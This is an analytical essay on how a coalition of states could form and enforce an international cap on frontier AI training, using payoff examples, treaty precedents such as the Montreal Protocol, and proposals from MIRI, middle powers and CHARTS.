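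Nine of the students could in principle contribute enough to make up for a tenth who gave nothing. Under a training limit, one state can't make up for another's racing by restraining itself more. States therefore can't excuse free riding by expecting others to cover for them, but a single capable state can make the limit fail.

A cap gives states an exact number, which a scientific warning does not. However, exceeding it by 5% would probably not cause a disaster, so the number alone doesn't deter anyone. The cap would work like the known threshold in the experiment only if every state expected the others to resume the race if it exceeded the cap. That threat would be believable if A or B broke the cap, but much less so if C did.

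## Starting with two states and admitting others

If C breaks the cap, A and B would lose by going back to the race, so C has little reason to believe they would do it. A and B could instead sign a binding cap between themselves and invite C to join later. C could no longer block the treaty, but it could stay out while A and B kept to the cap.

### How the order changes C's terms

Once A and B have signed, C will join only if it gets at least the 2 it would have outside, and A and B will admit it only if they keep at least the 3 they already share. C must therefore get between 2 and 3 of the 6 that a cap on all three is worth.

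If all three states negotiate at once and any refusal brings back the race, C could end up with anything from 0 to 6. A prior deal between A and B raises the least that C will accept and lowers the most it can demand. The table shows the results if the three split any surplus equally. The last row adds a penalty on outsiders.

| Procedure | Fallback of A and B | Fallback of C | Surplus | A and B get | C gets |
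|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three negotiate, and failure means a race | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B sign first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| A and B sign first and penalise outsiders by 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

Without a penalty, A and B give up 0.33 by signing first, but they keep their own deal if the talks with C fail. If any talks that include C fail with probability p, A and B can expect 4(1 − p) from three-way talks and 3 + 0.67(1 − p) from signing first. Signing first is better if p is above 10%, provided A and B are sure to reach a deal with each other.

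A and B also gain while they wait for C. If the benefits are spread evenly over five years and C takes two years to join, A and B collect 1.2 before it does, whereas two years of three-way talks would produce no benefits.

The order matters less if C already expects A and B to adopt a cap without it. C then demands at least 2 in three-way talks as well, so A and B gain nothing by delaying their own cap.

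### Why neither founder can be free to leave

These terms work only if A and B can't leave and free ride. While the treaty has two members, neither is tempted to leave, because that would leave the other alone and restart the race. After C joins, a founder might leave in the hope that the other two would keep the cap, an outcome worth 3 to A or 2.5 to B. Admitting C can therefore destabilise the treaty.

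If the surplus and the original 3 are each split equally, A and B each get 1.83 once C joins. If A thinks B and C would carry on without it with probability k, leaving is worth 3k to A, so A stays if k is below 61%. k probably is below 61%, because B would be holding back while A, the leading state, trained. B has slightly less reason to leave than A does. The founders therefore don't need an unbreakable commitment, but each has to doubt that the others would continue if it left.

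A treaty rule that members may end the agreement only by unanimous consent would not stop a determined state from leaving. Heitzig points out that such a rule in effect assumes some outside mechanism that keeps a party in an agreement it wants to leave. No such mechanism exists for the United States or China, so the founders would have to rely on the consequences of leaving to deter withdrawal.

### Penalties on outsiders

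If the members impose a penalty of 1.5 on any state outside the treaty, including a founder that leaves, the payoff from staying out falls from 3 to 1.5 for A, from 2.5 to 1 for B, and from 2 to 0.5 for C. The package of a cap and chip access is worth 3, 3 and 1 to them, so all three stay in, even if the other two would keep the treaty going after one left.

A third of this penalty is a safety margin. Under the package, A would break even by leaving and B would lose, so the penalty only needs to deter C, and 1 is enough. In general, the cap lowers C's payoff by 1 and free riding would raise it by 2, so C joins if its benefits from joining and the penalty it avoids add up to at least 3.

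| What C receives for joining | Penalty needed | C's gain over the race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −1 |
| Chips worth 2 | 1 | +1 |
| A payment of 3 | 0 | +2 |

A penalty of up to 2 only removes C's gain from free riding. A larger penalty leaves C worse off outside the agreement than it was in the original race, and A and B could use it to make C accept terms it would have rejected in three-way talks.

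C also has to believe that A and B would impose the penalty. If imposing it would leave them 0.4 worse off, they would do better to drop the matter once C had refused. Controls on chip exports are more credible than most penalties because they slow C's training and so make A and B safer, which a ban on C's food exports would not do.

The penalty depends on how much of C's trade the members control. If losing all its trade would lower C's payoff by 3, a coalition with a share s of that trade can impose a penalty of 3s. C then accepts the chip package if s is at least one third. Each state that joins raises the coalition's share of the trade of states still outside, so a coalition can become easier to enlarge as it grows.

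### The theory of small beginnings

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made the general case for starting small. They observed that multilateral organisations tend to grow rather than start out complete, and argued that founders can benefit from admitting states in sequence according to their preferences. They found that sequential admission greatly eases the trade-off between an agreement's breadth and its depth. People commonly assume that a broad agreement has to be shallow because it must suit its least willing member.

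Suppose five states prefer caps of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If they all negotiate at once and settle on the middle preference, the cap is 5. If the two most cautious states instead start alone, they can agree on 3, require a two-thirds vote for any change, and admit the others one at a time. Even when all five are members, the three newcomers have only 60% of the votes, so the cap stays at 3. A sixth member would give the newcomers two thirds and let them raise it. The founders also have to make membership attractive enough for a state that prefers 9 to accept 3.

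Downs and colleagues evaluated their argument with data from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Britain's entry in 1973 illustrates the founders' advantage and its limits. Britain had to accept a farm policy that the six founders had designed without it, but in 1984 it won a lasting rebate on its contributions.

The theory starts with the states that most want to cooperate, which might be the wrong ones for a training limit. A few willing states can partly clean up a shared sea by themselves, but a training cap would restrain nobody if the states that agreed to it trained no frontier models. The founders therefore have to include the states most capable of frontier training, even if others are more willing.

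Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, challenged the premise that admitting more states makes an agreement shallower. That trade-off follows from the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. In his bargaining model, states may set their policies at different levels, and the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. If the assumption is wrong, founders have less reason to delay admitting reluctant states.

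Suppose A and B want to open 40% of their data centres to inspectors and C will open only 20%. If all three must follow the same rule, admitting C could halve the share that A and B open. If each state can have its own level, A and B can stay at 40%. The training cap is harder to vary, because a higher cap for C would let it train the systems that A and B had given up. Gilligan's argument therefore supports admitting C early with lighter inspections, later deadlines or smaller contributions, but not with a much higher cap.

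Research on trade gives the sequential approach some further support. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups negotiating a first agreement have more varied preferences, which discourages deep commitments. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements.

### One treaty or many separate deals

After signing, A and B could offer every newcomer the same terms or bargain with each separately. Thompson and Verdier compare the two methods in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A multilateral agreement wastes incentives because it offers all states the same terms, whatever compliance costs them. Separate deals can match each state's costs, but they require a negotiation with each one.

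Suppose three states each need a payment of 1 to accept a cap, a fourth needs 2 and a fifth needs 4. A single offer that satisfied all five would cost 20. Five separate deals would cost 9. A standard offer of 1, with special deals for the last two states, would also cost 9 and take three negotiations instead of five. The saving disappears if the first three states find out what the fifth received and demand the same.

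Daniel Verdier used similar reasoning in a 2008 article to explain why the nuclear non-proliferation regime combined a general treaty with separate bargains for the harder cases. Ukraine, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances, reactor fuel and financial help. Those assurances did not stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014, so C might insist on immediate benefits.

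Later deals can also reduce the value of earlier ones. If C joined in exchange for scarce chips and A then offered a rival of C twice as many, C would lose part of what it had bargained for. *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT / WTO* (Staiger, 2004) analyses this problem in trade. Members of the world trading system must give one another equal treatment and exchange concessions of similar value, and these two rules protect governments that are absent from a bilateral negotiation. A training treaty could adopt the equal-treatment rule by extending to every member any relaxation of the cap that A and B allowed each other.

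### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, a coalition that penalises countries outside it. According to *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), members agree to a minimum level of emissions cuts and a minimum tariff on imports from non-members.

Nordhaus simulated climate coalitions among 15 regions, whose members charged tariffs of up to 10% on all goods from non-members. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. Small tariffs could sustain a large coalition if it required a low carbon price, but at $100 a tonne, the highest price he tried, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

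In the three-state example too, the more a treaty requires of newcomers, the higher the tariff has to be. If each percentage point of tariff costs C 0.2, a 5% tariff is enough to make it accept the cap with chip access, but it would take 15% to make it accept the cap with nothing in return.

Tariffs of this kind could influence a medium-sized trading state that wants modest gains from its AI programme, but are much less likely to influence a government that expects advanced AI to bring it a decisive military advantage. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which would be optimistic if the outsider were China or the United States.

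### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for combining penalties with payments. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987 to limit CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption, and it entered into force in January 1989. Most of the large consumers had therefore joined before many poorer countries had to decide.

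The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them in 1993. A country that stayed out could lose both its suppliers and its customers. Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply if they joined.

China and India wanted financial help as well as extra time to comply with the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed on a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They set it at $160 million for its first three years and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

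The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and fund worked at the same time, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Limiting CFCs was also easier than limiting frontier AI training would be. Companies were developing substitutes, the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if others did nothing, and no government thought CFCs would let it dominate its rivals.

Still, the trade rules have a close parallel in AI. They withheld the controlled product from outsiders, and relatively few countries made it. Even fewer can make advanced AI chips. The protocol also suggests when to offer payments, since its founders made their largest offer when they needed two particular outsiders to join.

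### Three proposals for AI

Proposals for building a coalition around a training limit differ most over who should join first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which the United States and China lead. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that other states start without them. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) describes an agreement called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards).

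| Proposal | First members | What outsiders face | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's coalition | The United States and China | No chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, then disruption of their projects | Both governments come to fear superintelligence |
| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population | Trade restrictions that can grow into full economic isolation | Economic pressure works before a superpower thinks it can win |
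| CHARTS | The United States and its allies, informally, then China | No AI chips, and possibly no equipment for making them | Alarm about AI spreads among policymakers in at least one of the two powers |

Under the agreement MIRI proposes, the United States and China would be the initial members of a governing Executive Council, which could later add states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

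Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor did. The two founding states would therefore have about two years to bring in other capable states or hold back those states' programmes.

States that join would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. MIRI also expects the founders to pay for much of the early monitoring, since the cost would otherwise put off small countries. The related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It goes further. *Article I* would let only parties carry out certain supervised AI activities or own and operate AI chips. *Article XII* would allow states to act against non-parties that try to develop superintelligence. Except in emergencies,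 they would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Cutting off chips would not hold back an outsider forever. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Suppose an outsider has one hundredth of the chips it needs, can't buy more, and loses a fifth of its stock each year as chips wear out. Its effective computing power would still grow 2.4 times a year and be sufficient after 5.3 years. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, it would need 25 years. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, although research is much harder to monitor.

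MIRI's plan also covers founders that leave. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its large computing clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence. The penalty is severe as written, but if either the United States or China left, the other would have to enforce it.

The plan therefore depends on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These cases show that a common danger can outweigh deep hostility, but the danger was visible in each of them. MIRI also concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt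 might make the threat look smaller every year, yet MIRI wants the halt to be able to last for decades.

The middle-power agreement could take effect without the United States or China. It would do so once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so the first states to sign would not have to confront a superpower alone. The European Union and India together roughly meet both conditions. Without India, the founders would need several other populous countries, because the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people.

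Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, all members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* predicts that each new member will increase the disadvantages of staying out, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated. The rising share s in the trade example works the same way. But the plan requires this pressure to work on the superpowers, which depend least on other states.

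Suppose that joining the agreement and losing the AI race are each worth 0 to A, and that winning the race is worth 10. If A sees a 30% chance of winning, the penalty for staying out has to exceed 3. At 80%, it has to exceed 8. According to the proposal, even total isolation might fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach. The proposal is therefore most promising early on, but that is also when governments are least likely to be alarmed enough to risk a trade war with the United States or China.

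**CHARTS.** Guest thinks it about 50% likely that the easiest route is for the United States and its main allies to agree informally on what they want and then negotiate with China, and 30% likely that it is talks between the United States and China alone. China would probably not want a limit that left out American allies capable of building advanced AI, such as Britain. The choice depends largely on whether the United States and its allies can negotiate as one party. If they can't, including the allies would bring back the delays of negotiating with many states.

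Guest is doubtful about an agreement led by other countries because he sees no good way for them to compel the United States and China to join. The middle-power plan is an attempt to give them one.

He thinks there is about a 90% chance that CHARTS would require a "risk awareness moment" among policymakers in at least one of the two powers, after which extreme measures become possible. One alarmed power might be enough, because it could pay the other to join. If the public and policymakers in both countries were alarmed, and advocates pushed hard for the agreement, he estimates a 60% chance that the American side would agree on its aims. If it did, he estimates a 70% chance of serious talks with China, or about 40% overall. These figures are his personal judgements from 2023.

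Guest then expects the states to take about four years to sign, with a range of two to eight. He bases this on how long earlier agreements took.

| Type of agreement | Average negotiating time | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 3.4 years | 10% |
| First agreements on main types of nuclear weapons | 3.9 years | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer states | 9.4 years | 20% |
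| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 3.2 years | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the inspection agreements. The multilateral agreements took less time on average than the two-party nuclear ones. This doesn't show that large groups negotiate faster, because the averages cover only talks that succeeded and the agreements dealt with very different subjects.

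Taking four years to bring C into the agreement would be too slow if C is three years behind A and the cap is fixed at A's present level, because C could reach the cap a year before signing. A and B could start talks with C before they finish their own, slow C down with export controls, or let the cap rise at half the rate of C's progress, which would give them six years before C reaches it.

### Pax Silica, a coalition without a training limit

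The United States already leads a growing AI coalition, Pax Silica, but its purpose is to secure supply chains. Representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel joined the United States in signing its founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA. By June 2026 it had at least 20 member countries and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

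On 15 November 2026, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories describe the technologies and infrastructure they consider essential to AI supply chains and call protecting them a shared endeavour. They also plan working groups on five proposed topics, including supply chains, security and AI adoption, but the declaration contains no limit on training.

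Pax Silica shows that a small group can expand quickly when joining requires little of members. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, which strongly criticizes the EU's decision to join, describes the founding declaration as non-binding. Participation seems to fall as the subject becomes more sensitive. The National reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June, while ten signed the November text on security. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

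The group could in principle help to enforce a cap, because several of its members supply chips or the equipment to make them. However, its American sponsors present it as a way to win the race. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, said in a speech published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that supply chains are one of three fronts on which America needs victory. MIRI's plan would have China help to run the controls, but current American chip controls are aimed largely at China, so Beijing would have little reason to trust the group as a neutral enforcer.

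Pax Silica could also make a middle-power coalition harder to form. India and the EU, which could launch one almost by themselves, are both members. They would have to impose trade restrictions on the leader of a group they joined for better access to AI technology.

### Costs to outsiders and the question of legitimacy

A two-state deal can make its founders safer at other countries' expense. In the three-state example, C ends up worse off than in the race if A and B impose a penalty of 3 and offer nothing in return. The founders could also set the cap just above their own largest models, which would preserve their lead over everyone else. They could claim that C had consented, even though C would have agreed only because they had made refusal worse.

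The answer depends partly on how dangerous C's training is. If it would put other countries at serious risk, A and B have a reasonable case for making C bear some of the burden of stopping it, but not for keeping all the gains themselves. With the chip package and a penalty of 1, all three states do better than in the race, so A and B can't claim that harsher terms are necessary.

Scher and colleagues defend a small council by arguing that it can change the rules quickly. Speed matters if AI methods improve unexpectedly, but states that join would be accepting limits that two rivals could later change without them. A compromise might let the founders tighten the cap quickly in an emergency and give all members a vote on making the change permanent.

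Legitimacy also affects enforcement, since many countries would have to apply the export controls. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that unilateral and coercive use of export controls endangers the multilateral regimes and the legitimacy of such controls in general. Governments that see the rules as a tool of the two leading states would have less reason to stop their companies from evading the rules.

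### Rival blocs and missing suppliers

States facing penalties might respond by trading more with each other. If the coalition controls half of C's trade, it can impose a penalty of 1.5. If C shifts enough trade to other outsiders to cut that share to 30%, the penalty falls to 0.9, and C no longer accepts the chip package.

How serious this is depends on who the founders are. A bloc opposed to both the United States and China would lack the two leading AI powers and many of its members' main trading partners. A coalition of the United States and its allies would leave China free to organise the opposition, and Xi has already offered the BRICS countries shared AI services. VOA reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Guest's plan for an informal understanding among allies,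 rather than a treaty, might reduce this problem, but China would still face a position that others had settled in advance.

The founders also depend on suppliers that may not have signed. Suppose a fourth state makes equipment that C needs for its chips. If it keeps selling to C, the penalty on C falls from 1.5 to 0.5. C would then get 1.5 outside and only 1 from the package, so it would refuse. A and B together get 6 from the package and 3 without C, so the supplier's help is worth up to 3 to them, and the supplier can demand much more than the value of its lost sales.

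The Netherlands, where ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, is in a similar position. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the Match Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). That bill would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China. Evidently, a supplier can join a coalition without accepting every control the coalition's leader wants. The Dutch might be more willing to withhold equipment under a treaty that China had also signed, since they would no longer have to choose between two large customers.

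Taiwan's chip factories pose a harder problem, because China would object to Taiwan signing the treaty. The United States could apply the treaty's export rules to Taiwanese chips through its own law, which already covers some foreign products made with American technology. That would avoid the question of whether to recognize Taiwan as a state, but China would then depend on the United States to enforce a large part of the treaty.
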